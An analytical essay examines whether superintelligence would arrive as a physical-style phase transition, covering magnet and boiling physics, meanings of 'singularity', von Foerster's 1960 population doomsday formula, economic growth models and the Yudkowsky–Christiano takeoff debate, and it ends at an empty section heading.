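# Superintelligence as a phase transition, and whether humans can conceive of the world after it

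## What a phase transition is, and what is claimed about superintelligence

Superintelligence usually means an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive work. Writers often make two claims about it together. The first is that it will arrive as a phase transition, a change of kind like water turning to steam. The second is that people living before the change cannot conceive of the world after it. Either claim could be true without the other, because superintelligence could arrive gradually and still produce a world we can't conceive of now, or arrive suddenly and produce one that people can describe fairly easily.

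Both claims are older than today's AI, but company executives have lately begun to talk as though the event were under way. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a podcast on July 25, 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Riemer and Peter (2026) reject that remark in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*. Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, wrote "Superintelligence is arriving" in a post reported in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. It is hard to judge whether such statements are true without first defining their terms. "Phase transition" has an exact meaning in physics, but "singularity" has at least three meanings when applied to history.

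### Water and magnets

A phase transition is a change in the large-scale state of a system when some condition crosses a critical value. Physicists call that condition, such as temperature, the control parameter. The quantity that distinguishes the phases, such as density, is the order parameter. In an abrupt, or first-order, transition, the order parameter jumps. In a continuous transition, it changes without a jump but starts to behave differently at the critical value.

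Boiling is a familiar example of an abrupt phase transition. At ordinary pressure, water is a liquid just below 100 °C and a gas just above it, filling about 1,600 times the volume, with no stage of intermediate density. A pot at the boiling point holds both phases, with bubbles of vapor in the liquid. The heat added at this point, called latent heat, pulls molecules apart without raising the temperature. Boiling a pot dry takes more than five times as much heat as warming the same water from freezing to boiling. Very clean water in a smooth vessel can stay liquid above 100 °C, because the first bubble is hard to form, and then boil violently at a small disturbance. Cooling steam can also stay a gas below 100 °C until droplets have something to form on. The temperature at which the change happens can therefore depend on whether the water is being heated or cooled, which physicists call hysteresis,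 and a system can remain for some time in a state that is no longer the stable one.

Iron loses its magnetization through a continuous phase transition. Each atom acts like a tiny magnet, or spin, and tends to line up with its neighbors, while heat jostles the spins out of line. As the iron warms toward 770 °C, its magnetization falls to zero without a jump. In *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, Kadanoff (2009) works through the simplest theory of this transition, which Pierre Curie and Pierre Weiss developed, in three steps.

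1. Put a single spin, which can point up (+1) or down (−1), in a magnetic field of strength *h*, measured relative to the temperature. Its average value is tanh *h*, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to +1.
2. In the iron, each spin also feels its neighbors. Replace their fluctuating values with their average, *m*. The spin then feels an effective field of *h* + *m/t*, where *t* is the temperature divided by its critical value.
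3. The spin in question is no different from any other, so its own average must also be *m*. With no outside field, that gives *m* = tanh(*m/t*).

The magnetization appears on both sides of the equation because the spins align one another. One solution is always *m* = 0. Above *t* = 1 there is no other, because tanh(*m/t*) is smaller than *m* for every positive *m*. Below *t* = 1, the curve tanh(*m/t*) starts out steeper than the straight line *m* and then flattens, so the two also cross at a positive value of *m* and at its negative. The zero solution becomes unstable, and the iron settles into one of the other two. The size of the magnetization is about 0.17 at *t* = 0.99, 0.53 at 0.9, and 0.96 at 0.5.

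The magnetization never jumps in that series, yet the iron has changed in kind, because it has no preferred direction just above the critical temperature and has one just below. The magnetization also grows very unevenly as the iron cools. Close to the critical point *m* is roughly √(3(1 − *t*)), so it rises by 0.17 in the first hundredth of cooling. It rises by only 0.04 over the second half, from *t* = 0.5 to absolute zero. Someone who took no measurements near the critical point could easily mistake this continuous change for a jump.

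The same magnet can also make an abrupt transition. At *t* = 0.9, as an external field goes from slightly negative to slightly positive, the stable magnetization jumps from −0.53 to +0.53. At *t* = 1.1, the same change in the field takes the magnetization smoothly through zero. Whether the magnet changes abruptly therefore depends on which variable changes and from what starting point.

Before a continuous transition, a system responds more and more strongly to small disturbances, a warning that abrupt transitions may lack. Above the critical temperature, the equation gives a magnetization of *h* × *t*/(*t* − 1) in response to a weak field *h*. That is twice the field at *t* = 2, eleven times at 1.1 and about a hundred times at 1.01, so an experimenter who applies weak fields to the iron can tell when the transition is near. Water just below its boiling point shows no such increase in response.

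The line between liquid and vapor on water's phase diagram ends at a critical point, at high temperature and pressure. An experimenter can take water around that point, from ordinary liquid to ordinary steam, without crossing any transition. Kadanoff mentions this route, but elsewhere in the same article he infers from the difference between ice and liquid water that a transition must lie between them. He is right about melting, but the inference doesn't hold in general, because a smooth path can connect two very different states.

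### No real transition is perfectly sharp

Strictly speaking, the jump in a phase transition is an idealization. To calculate how a magnet behaves, a physicist adds up one smooth, positive term for each possible arrangement of its spins and takes the logarithm. If the number of spins is finite, so is the number of terms, and the result is smooth. A corner or jump can appear only if the sum is infinite. More generally, a sharp phase transition needs some infinity in the system, a result that Kadanoff (2010), in *Theories of Matter*, calls the "extended singularity theorem." Physicists took a while to accept this. At a 1937 meeting in memory of Johannes van der Waals, the audience could not agree whether the standard theory could explain a sharp transition, and the chairman put the question to a vote.

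In a real magnet, the change gets steeper as the number of spins grows, until it is indistinguishable from a jump. Lavis, Kühn and Frigg (2021), in *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite*, describe "incipient singularities" in large finite systems and propose to identify them by checking whether the behavior of increasingly large systems converges on that of the infinite one. Random fluctuations grow only as the square root of the number of constituents, so in ordinary matter, which has around 10²³, they come to about one part in 300 billion. In a system of 10,000 parts they come to one part in a hundred, and the transition is visibly blurred.

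Societies and computer systems are finite, and small by this standard, so they cannot have a literal singularity. A claim that AI will bring a sharp break must therefore mean that some change will be very steep relative to some scale. Simple equations can also make a transition look sharper than it is in the system they describe. The magnet equation gives a perfectly sharp corner even for a handful of spins, where no corner can exist, and Kadanoff considers this a grave failure of the approximation.

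### Fast is not the same as abrupt

How fast a change happens is a separate question from whether it is discontinuous. A pot of water on a low flame changes phase at one exact temperature but may take an hour to boil dry. A quantity that doubles every week grows very fast, along a curve with no break in it. Writers on AI call the passage to superintelligence a "takeoff", and AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to the field, notes that a takeoff can be continuous and still become very fast. Its example is the researcher Paul Christiano's "slow takeoff", which ends in hyperbolic growth, where the growth rate rises with size so fast that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date.

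*Superintelligence: A Cosmic Phase Transition*, an essay on David Orban's website, holds that the arrival of superintelligence will be a blink of an eye on cosmological or biological timescales, whether it takes hours or years. That may well be true, but it is also true of the spread of the railways. The Industrial Revolution looks like a sudden jump on a chart of the last ten thousand years and a gradual rise on a chart of the years from 1750 to 1850. Calling a change abrupt requires an earlier trend to compare it with. A useful measure is the size of the discontinuity, meaning how far a jump rises above the trend, counted in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a test score has risen by 10 points a year and then jumps 50 points above trend overnight, that is a five-year discontinuity. A 50-point rise over a year is not a discontinuity if the score was already rising at that rate.

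A sudden change in what a technology can do also differs from a sudden change in its effect on the world. Suppose the running cost of a machine falls by a tenth every year. While it stays above a worker's wage, nobody buys the machine. Soon after it drops below, a whole trade may switch, so the effect is sudden even though the improvement was steady. The reverse happened with printing. The press sharply cut the cost of copying in the 1450s, but its diffusion and governance took decades, as Makrehchi (2025) points out in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*. So an abrupt transition inside an AI laboratory would not necessarily cause one in society, and a machine that improves steadily could still cause one.

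People also confuse a change of level with a change of growth rate. If an economy growing by 2 percent a year switches to 20 percent, its size doesn't jump on the day of the switch, but ten years later it is about six times as large, instead of 1.2 times. This is closer to the magnet than to the kettle, since the quantity is continuous and only its slope changes suddenly. Some writers on AI call both kinds of change "discontinuous", so people who expect quite different charts believe that they agree. Someone who expects one decisive invention would expect a step in the chart of capability, while someone who expects AI systems to speed up AI research would expect a bend.

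### Three meanings of "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving smoothly or has no finite value. The corner in the magnet's curve is one, and so is the center of a black hole, where the equations of relativity break down. The newsletter essay *Is This the Singularity?* calls this breakdown "the physical equivalent of dividing by zero". Writers who applied the word to human history borrowed different parts of this meaning.

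The oldest use concerns accelerating change. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam did not mention a superhuman mind, and the idea is older than the conversation. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) finds it in the work of the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived a law of acceleration from the doubling rate of coal extraction. He later extended the law to thought and expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, though coal extraction did not grow that way.

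I. J. Good, a British statistician, proposed a mechanism for the idea in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first such machine in the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but that does not refute his argument, which depends largely on whether each round of improvement makes the next one easier or harder.

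The third meaning is that prediction fails. Fisher and Severini credit the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge with the first published statement, in 1983, that a technological singularity was inevitable. Vinge compared the moment when humans create minds greater than their own to the center of a black hole, which nobody can see into. He explained this view at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium that The Decoder has republished. There he calls the singularity "a point where our models must be discarded" and reports that science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future". He also says he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

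Vinge's paper contains all three ideas, and many later writers adopted them together. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI risk, objected to this in 2007. He divided the subject into three schools, Accelerating Change, Intelligence Explosion and Event Horizon, and pointed out that their bolder claims conflict. For example, someone who predicts when future inventions will arrive by extending a curve cannot also hold that the future is wholly unpredictable beyond a certain point. The division into three is a simplification, since the philosopher Anders Sandberg later arrived at nine overlapping versions.

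None of the three meanings requires a phase transition. Accelerating change can follow one smooth curve. An intelligence explosion is a change in growth rate, which may or may not have a threshold. The failure of prediction concerns what observers can foresee, and could occur with gradual change as well as sudden change. Altman's remark fits the first meaning best. It fits the third poorly, because he went on to predict that what was coming would be "hugely positive".

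### "Phase transition" as a figure of speech

People now use the physics term "phase transition" loosely. The physicists Sean Carroll and Geoffrey West have used it to interpret human history, and papers on AI use it in senses that contradict one another.

Williams (2025), in *Intelligence Sequencing and the Path-Dependence of Intelligence Evolution*, describes the development of intelligence as "a phase transition in functional state space". Williams argues that if artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks) arrives before a cooperative network that Williams calls decentralized collective intelligence, the world settles permanently into a centralized, power-seeking state. Williams lists things that might trigger the shift, including computational efficiency and network connectivity, but gives no critical values for them.

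The physics is also shaky. Williams defines a phase transition as a discontinuous shift and gives superconductivity as an example, but without a magnetic field, a metal becomes superconducting through a continuous transition. He also presents the transitions as irreversible, or nearly so, and cites Bose–Einstein condensates, which form in some very cold gases. Warming the gas destroys the condensate. Hysteresis is weaker than the lock-in his argument requires, because a system with hysteresis can still return to its earlier state, though by a different path. Lock-in may still be a real danger with AI, but the case for it has to come from economics and politics.

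Makrehchi presents phase transitions as a reassuring alternative to singularities, arguing that history contains no true singularities, only phase transitions, which are "rapid but still governable shifts". The examples are printing, the Black Death, the Industrial Revolution, nuclear weapons, the internet and the invention of writing. Makrehchi describes writing as spreading slowly over centuries, so even "rapid" applies only loosely. Williams uses the same term to mark the loss of control, whereas Makrehchi uses it for change that institutions can absorb.

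Makrehchi does offer something testable in its place, a set of five signs that AI has left the normal pattern of technological progress:

- simple scaling models stop predicting performance;
- systems materially improve their own training or deployment without human oversight;
- harm grows faster than audits and incident reports can contain it;
- computing power, energy and data stop being bottlenecks;
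- labor markets, schools and law face changes within months that they would need years to absorb.

Only the failure of forecasts bears directly on whether the change is abrupt. The others concern mechanism, control and effects, and any of them could happen even if the change were smooth.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) is more cautious overall. It treats machine intelligence as a continuum and discusses four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence: scaling up existing methods, new paradigms, large collectives of agents, and AI that improves itself. It allows that "the image of a single transformative step change" on the arrival of AGI could be inaccurate. The four routes make it hard to apply the physics concept strictly, because each suggests a different control parameter, and a threshold on one need not be a threshold on another.

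The claim that a change was or will be a phase transition is only a figure of speech unless the person making it answers five questions.

1. **What changes?** There has to be an order parameter that somebody could measure before and after, as one can measure the density of water. "Intelligence" and "civilization" will not do until someone says how to measure them.
2. **What drives it?** Candidates might be population, brain size or computing power. The date is not a control parameter, since water does not boil because it is noon.
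3. **Is there a threshold?** Below some value of the driver the old state should persist, and above it the system should go over to another. A curve that simply gets steeper has no such value. Exponential growth seems to have a "knee", but the knee moves when one redraws the axes.
4. **Does a stable new state follow?** Steam stays steam for as long as it stays hot. A boom that collapses is not a new phase, and neither is growth that merely continues.
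5. **Does the jump survive another measure?** When water boils, its density, its energy content and the speed of sound in it all jump at the same temperature. A pass mark of 50, by contrast, turns a rise from 49 to 51 into a leap from failure to success, and the leap vanishes as soon as someone looks at the marks.

A change can fail several of these tests and still be enormous. The expansion of the world economy since 1800, for example, has been gradual but still hugely important.

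### Foreseeing a world and understanding it

The other claim is that people living now cannot conceive of the world after superintelligence. "Conceive" can mean foreseeing what that world will be like or understanding it once it exists, and Vinge's essay moves between the two senses. If our models "must be discarded", people cannot foresee that world, but they could still build new models afterwards. When he imagines humans living among benevolent machine gods, in a universe "we never really understood", he denies them understanding as well. The difference matters because people who cannot foresee a change can still learn as it unfolds and correct their mistakes, but waiting will not help if they cannot understand it even then.

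Heike Kamerlingh Onnes's laboratory in Leiden provides examples of both a phase transition that was partly predicted and one that was not. In the early 1900s he wanted to liquefy helium, which nobody had done. Van der Waals had found that one equation roughly describes most simple fluids, once their pressures, temperatures and densities are expressed as fractions of their critical values. Kamerlingh Onnes used data from higher temperatures and pressures to extrapolate how helium would behave in the cold, and Kadanoff credits this with giving him enough information to design the first liquefaction, which he achieved in 1908. He had worked out a good deal about what lay beyond a phase transition from measurements made before it. Three years later, using liquid helium to cool his samples, he found that the electrical resistance of mercury vanished at about four degrees above absolute zero. No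 theory had predicted superconductivity, and physicists had no satisfactory microscopic explanation until John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer published one in 1957. Physicists now teach that explanation to students.

So a transition does not by itself prevent people from foreseeing what lies beyond it, and they can later come to understand what they failed to foresee, in this case after 46 years. But circumstances helped in both cases. Kamerlingh Onnes could draw on observations of other fluids condensing, whereas nobody has observed another civilization building a superintelligence. Mercury behaved the same way in 1957 as in 1911, so theorists could take as long as they needed to explain it, but AI systems may keep changing while people are still trying to understand them.

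## World population and the infinity predicted for November 2026

The most exact forecast of a singularity in human affairs came from population figures, and its date has now passed. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, took 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and fitted one curve to them:

*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

Here *N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. As *t* approaches 2026.87, the denominator approaches zero and the predicted population goes to infinity. That decimal corresponds to November 13, which in 2026 was a Friday and the birthday of Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois. The exact day was a joke, according to the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, interviewed in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026). The number of people now alive refutes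 the formula, but the passing of that Friday does not, because the published margin of error is 5.5 years either way.

### Why the formula reaches infinity

Ecologists usually assume that crowding slows growth. In their standard model, the growth rate falls in a straight line as numbers rise, and the population follows an S-shaped, or logistic, curve that levels off. Fruit fly populations in milk bottles grow roughly this way. Von Foerster and colleagues supposed that the human growth rate instead rises with numbers, because creatures that communicate can form coalitions, and larger coalitions cope better with nature. Economists later argued similarly that more people have more ideas, that everyone can copy one person's better plow, and that the extra food supports more people.

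The simplest version of this feedback makes the growth rate proportional to the population, so doubling the population doubles its percentage growth rate. With *a* as a constant, the yearly increase is then *a* × *N*², compared with *a* × *N* for ordinary exponential growth. The equation is easiest to solve using 1/*N*, one person's share of the world, which calculus shows falls by *a* every year. Because it falls at a constant rate, this share reaches zero at a finite date, *t*₀, when the population becomes infinite. The solution is *N* = 1/(*a* × (*t*₀ − *t*)), which is called hyperbolic growth. The exponent of 0.99 in the fitted formula is so close to 1 that the simple version gives nearly the same curve.

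Unlike an exponential, whose doubling time is constant, a hyperbola of this kind doubles in half the time left before it reaches infinity. That is about 34 years in 1960 and 13 in 2000. (The 1960 paper prints the fraction as 0.445, but its general equation gives 0.50.) Shendruk (2026) calculates in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the population should have been doubling about every six months by the end of 2025.

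The curve published in 1960 missed the historical population estimates by only about 7 percent on average. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have used the formula and the population figures of his day to predict the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. But when they ran the formula backward, for fun, it gave a population of one about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. For the year 1 it gives some 95 million people, while most modern estimates are around twice that or more. So the formula describes a limited stretch of history, and its success there was weak evidence about earlier or later periods.

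### How the curve broke

The formula predicted world population well for a surprisingly long time. In the table below, counts up to 1960 come from Our World in Data's *Population Growth*, and later counts come from the United Nations.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Estimate or count (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1700 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| 1800 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| 1900 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
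| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |
| 2024 | 63 | 8.2 |

Even with the date moved to 2032, the late end of its margin, and the other constants unchanged, the formula gives about 15 billion people for 2020. With the original date, it gives around 5 trillion for November 1, 2026. The real figure was about 8.3 billion, according to *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026).

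World population totals suggest that the formula failed in the 1990s, but the growth rate had stopped rising as the formula required in the 1960s. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula's accuracy began to falter around 1993, and the mathematician Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. The formula requires a growth rate that never stops rising, from 1.5 percent a year in 1960 to 3.7 in 2000 and 14 in 2020. Our World in Data's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* shows that the actual rate peaked in 1963 at over 2 percent; it is now 0.9 percent. Because growth in the 1960s was well above what the formula required, population built up a lead that took three decades to disappear.

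Doubling times show the same break. The population grew from one billion to two in a little over 120 years, and from two billion to four in 47 years. On a hyperbola each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the next should have taken about 24 years, but it took 48.

Families had fewer children, which IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* attributes to better access to contraception, more education and paid work for women, and the move to cities. Cohen says von Foerster did not allow for people choosing smaller families. This criticism is slightly unfair, because the last part of the 1960 paper proposes a "peoplo-stat" to hold the population steady by roughly halving the birth rate and reducing the average family to just over two children. Von Foerster and colleagues expected this to be extraordinarily difficult and discussed taxes and legislation. The global birth rate has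 since fallen by more than half, mostly without any such mechanism.

The loop broke at only one link, when parents stopped using extra goods to raise more children. More people still produced more ideas, and the ideas still produced more food and goods. It is therefore an open question whether output could keep accelerating when population does not. Some economists are interested in AI that does research because it would let people turn output into more researchers again.

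### From population to economic output

In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson replaced the single curve with three exponential modes of growth, fitted to estimates of world output over two million years. Output doubled every 224,000 years in the hunting mode, every 909 years in the farming mode, and every 6.3 years in the industrial mode. The world economy as a whole has not yet reached the industrial pace because farming and industry are still mixed. Each mode grew roughly 150 to 250 times as fast as the one before it. After another step of that size, output would double every nine to sixteen days.

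The changeovers were short compared with the doubling times they ended. The Industrial Revolution took perhaps two centuries to transform the leading economies, a fraction of one farming-era doubling. In 2008, Hanson estimated that if the next changeover were as gradual relative to the doubling time before it, the economy would be doubling every year within about three years of the first clear departure from trend. This picture resembles a phase transition more than the hyperbola does, because it has distinct regimes with bends between them. But two past changeovers are a small sample, and the output figures for the hunting era are little more than guesses about population. Hanson described the evidence for a coming mode as weak.

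Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette kept the hyperbolic model in a 2001 paper in *Physica A*. They found that both population and economic output had grown faster than exponentially for most of recorded history, and that both were consistent with a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years. They knew that population growth had already slowed, but they interpreted the slowdown as the rounding seen near a transition in any finite system, and therefore as a sign that humanity had begun the shift to a new regime. Such rounding does occur in physics, but the argument is hard to refute when applied to history because continued acceleration and a slowdown would both count in its favor.

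*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), a study for the funder Open Philanthropy, presents a model in which growth depends on the size of the economy, as in von Foerster's equation, but is also subject to random shocks at every moment. The effects of a shock last, because a century of good shocks leaves a larger economy, which then grows faster. The model therefore produces a range of possible histories and of dates at which output explodes. A later version of the study, Roodman (2026), fits the model to gross world product since at least 10,000 BCE and finds an explosion all but inevitable, with a median year of 2047.

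Most of the historical observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions. Only a fifth would fall there if the model were well calibrated, so the fit is suspiciously close, perhaps because the ancient figures are smooth reconstructions. A more serious problem is that the model predicts growth of roughly 7 percent a year for an economy of today's size, while the world economy grows at about 3. On a hyperbola the growth rate rises most slowly at first, so an economy that still has to climb from 3 to 7 percent is a long way from rapid acceleration.

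Roodman concludes from his result that theory explains accelerating growth more easily than constant growth, and that the world system may be less stable than the last two centuries make it look. He does not treat the result as a forecast of infinite output. This reading seems right, because when growth causes further growth, steady growth needs a special balance of forces, and explosion and collapse are both easier to produce.

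### West's cities and Carroll's propane

The physicist Geoffrey West reached the same mathematics from data about cities. In a 2007 paper, he, Luís Bettencourt and other colleagues found that measures of innovation and wealth rise with roughly the 1.2 power of a city's population, so a city twice the size produces about 15 percent more per person. This feedback is much weaker than von Foerster's, where the corresponding power is 2. But if growth depends on that output, any power above 1 still leads to infinity at a finite date, though weaker feedback makes that date later.

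West returned to the subject in a 2024 lecture at Johns Hopkins University, which the physicist Sean Carroll discussed on his podcast soon afterwards. Carroll (2024) had never taken the technological singularity very seriously, partly because its supporters counted "innovations" without clearly defining them. West's argument did not depend on AI. He had measured how quickly people adopt new technologies, which is easier to define than an innovation, and found that adoption keeps getting faster.

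West showed the audience a graph of propane's heat capacity, the heat needed to warm it by one degree, against temperature. The curve climbs ever more steeply as the propane approaches a phase transition, in theory to infinity, and then comes back down on the other side, where the propane is in a different state with an ordinary heat capacity. Carroll proposes that a singularity in the curves of human history might likewise signal a phase transition, after which people would settle into a new equilibrium, a stable way of living that could be better or worse than the present one. He puts the shift less than a hundred years away, but says the physics only suggests such a shift and does not prove it.

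The analogy with a phase transition is better than most because the formulas are almost identical. Just above its critical temperature, a magnet's response to a weak field grows as one over the distance to the critical point, and von Foerster's population grows as one over the time left. But von Foerster's formula depends on time rather than temperature. An experimenter can hold a magnet at any temperature, approach the transition from either side and repeat the measurement, and none of that is possible with time. The infinity in a growth equation comes from feedback, and the mathematics contains no second phase. A system can follow such an equation until it runs out of some resource and stops growing.

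The comparison has further gaps when checked against the five questions that separate a phase transition from a figure of speech. Population and output are measurable, but Carroll offers no measure of a "way of living" that would show whether the new phase had begun. He suggests climate and energy, biology, and computing as the driver, but gives no critical value for any of them. Von Foerster's curve also has no threshold before it reaches infinity, because the population always doubles in half the remaining time, in the year 1000 as in 1960. The predicted date also depends on who does the fitting. Two fits to population alone give 2026 and 2052, and Roodman's output model gives 2047.

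The best candidate for a stable new state is the one produced by the demographic transition, the shift from many births and early deaths to few births and long lives. None of these curves predicted it. The transition ended the acceleration and led to a different regime, in which the UN expects world population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slightly, according to IBTimes UK. But the change spread country by country over many decades, and nobody yet knows whether birth rates will settle at a level that keeps the population steady.

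West and Carroll draw different conclusions from the propane graph. According to Carroll, West thinks people can avoid the singularity by continuing to innovate. Past data show moments when society moved from one growth curve to another, and each move postpones the singularity. But the moves have to come faster and faster. If each interval were half the last, with intervals of 40 years, then 20, then 10, an unlimited number of moves would fit into 80 years, and society would again face an infinity at a finite date. Innovation can therefore avoid the singularity only if the intervals stop shrinking or growth slows for some other reason.

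### Exponentials, S-curves and the same data

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, raised a simpler objection in his 2006 essay *The Singularity Is Always Near*. An exponential looks like a singularity from any point on it, because the curve looks nearly vertical ahead and flat behind. Shifting an exponential in time is the same as stretching it vertically, so charts drawn in 1900 and 2000 have the same shape once each is scaled to fit the page.

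This argument rules out many popular charts, but it does not apply to a true hyperbola, whose special date is the same wherever the observer stands. In practice, a hyperbola is hard to tell from an exponential. Carroll warns that a short run of noisy data may fit an exponential, a curve heading for infinity or the early part of an S-curve equally well. "It is incredibly dangerous to extrapolate," he says in the same episode, citing Covid-19 cases, which seemed to grow exponentially at any given moment but rose and fell in waves. He thinks one needs a theory of why the quantity grows, and admits that he does not understand West's theory well enough to judge it.

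Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, argue for S-curves. They count notable AI systems from 1950 to 2023 and fit the running total with the sum of three logistic curves, one for each historical wave of AI research. The three waves level off at about 15, 63 and 1,665 systems. The third, the deep-learning wave, grows fastest around 2024 and fades between 2035 and 2040. They conclude that a technological singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

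Their model fits far better than a plain exponential, but only slightly better than a "log-periodic power law", a curve from a family Sornette uses that has a singularity at a finite date. On the total count, the two models score 168.55 and 168.88 on a standard measure that penalizes extra parameters, a negligible difference. The same 73 years of data therefore support a curve that levels off about as well as one that breaks down at a critical date.

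The ceiling on the third wave is also mostly guesswork. All the data come from before the fitted midpoint, when a logistic curve has not yet begun to slow, so small errors in the counts can change the estimated ceiling a lot. The fit also doesn't rule out a fourth wave. Jin and colleagues make their forecast assuming no fundamental breakthrough, but they expect one before the third wave ends. A series of S-curves, each much larger than the last, can add up to an exponential or something steeper, which is roughly what Hanson and West describe.

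Later events have tested the forecast only in part. The fitted curve implies about 96 new notable systems a year at the 2024 peak and still more than 90 in 2026, a drop too small to distinguish from noise. The same researchers' fits to the number of AI papers are easier to check. The fit for papers on language puts the fastest growth around 2022 and implies that the yearly number should have fallen to about half its peak by 2026. That is very hard to reconcile with the rush into language models after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The main count of systems won't provide a clear test until about 2030, when the curve implies only 65 new systems a year, a third below the peak. Even that would test only how many notable systems people build each year, which could fall while the best systems improve rapidly.

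## The step from apes to humans

Population and economic output grew while human brains barely changed, so writers who expect a jump in intelligence itself usually cite an older event, the evolution of humans from apes. Our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees roughly six or seven million years ago, which is not long in evolutionary terms, and the two brains still have much the same layout. Yet humans have walked on the Moon, while chimpanzees use tools such as twigs to fish for termites. If a modest change to a brain could make that much difference, perhaps a modest change to an AI system could too.

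### Yudkowsky's argument

The most detailed version comes from Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. It runs roughly as follows.

1. Natural selection is a slow way to design anything. A mutation that gives its carriers a 3 percent advantage has only a 6 percent chance of spreading at all, and needs about 875 generations to spread through a population of 500,000. A mutation that is useful only in combination with it has to wait until it is common.
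2. Only a few hundred thousand generations separate humans from the ancestor they share with chimpanzees. That left time for many small adjustments but not for a new kind of organ, and the human brain does look like an enlarged chimpanzee brain.
3. The adjustments kept paying off. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, so when a better design let it do the same work with less tissue, a smaller brain would have saved food. Brains grew instead, which means that extra thinking was worth its cost.
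4. Improvement did not get drastically harder. It took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million to get from there to *Homo sapiens*.
5. An AI system that redesigned itself would not have to wait for mutations to spread. It should therefore climb the same curve much faster, and speed up as it climbs.

Yudkowsky's argument involves no sudden jump until AI systems begin to improve themselves. He reads the fossil record as showing steady or slightly accelerating gains in intelligence. He admits that the dates can mislead, because selection for intelligence probably became stronger as hominids came to compete with their wits, so the later gains may have taken more selection than their timing suggests. He answers that mutations with tiny benefits rarely spread, so each improvement must still have brought a substantial benefit.

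In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written debate about how fast AI will advance, Yudkowsky made a bolder claim. He wrote that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of humans' "brain tech" but nowhere near 10 percent of humans' impact on the world. Abilities once used to chip hand axes and outwit rivals turned out to be enough to design nuclear plants. Since natural selection can add only a limited number of genes in the time available, he argued, there must be places in the space of possible minds where "you move a bump and get a lump of capability out the other side." He was claiming a discontinuity in how ability depends on design, not a sudden change from one year to the next.

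### Christiano's reply

Christiano had already answered the argument in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), which *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (Ngo, 2020) quotes at length. On his account, a chimpanzee's ability to invent tools or pass on techniques has very little effect on how many offspring it leaves. Natural selection therefore did little to improve those abilities, even where a simple genetic change would have improved them greatly. Selection also has no foresight, and it acts mostly on individuals, who gain little from teaching the next generation even when the group gains enormously. Once hominids lived in ways that rewarded these abilities, selection could quickly produce the improvements it had missed, which would explain why humans leapt ahead.

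AI developers try to make their systems useful, so if a simple change would make a system far more useful, Christiano expects somebody to make it early, while the system is still crude in other respects. The first systems with humanlike generality would then be much weaker than humans, and their usefulness would rise fairly smoothly from there. He defines a "slow" takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period (about 19 percent growth a year) before it first doubles within one year.

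In a shorter post, *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano bases his case on two observations, that a worse version of something is easier to build and that a worse AGI would have almost as big an impact. He names nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to the pattern. He is not certain of any of this, and Alexander (2022) reports in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

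The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah illustrates the reply in a comment under *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. A physics student who takes up abstract algebra late, to understand relativity, will learn it much faster than an ordinary beginner. The student's ability in algebra would jump without a matching jump in physics.

In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky answered that changing what is selected for does not change which minds are possible. Evolution produced humans by adding not very much to an animal that was good only at being an ape, so a short route to broad intelligence exists, and AI developers may find it too. He found it "very plausibly true" that AI would first become general in a form less sophisticated than a chimpanzee's brain, but he saw no reason why such a system should spend years transforming the economy before somebody ran it on a hundred times as much hardware. He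 thought Christiano was treating smooth progress as the default and explaining away the one relevant case.

Christiano seems right on the narrower point that a jump in a trait that evolution was not selecting for is weak evidence about how a quantity will change when engineers work on it every day.

 

But the reply assumes that developers can recognize easy improvements when they are within reach, and it doesn't identify what the improvement was in humans. It could have been a better individual brain or a change in the information passed between brains, and these would be different kinds of precedent for AI.

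### Brain size and neuron counts

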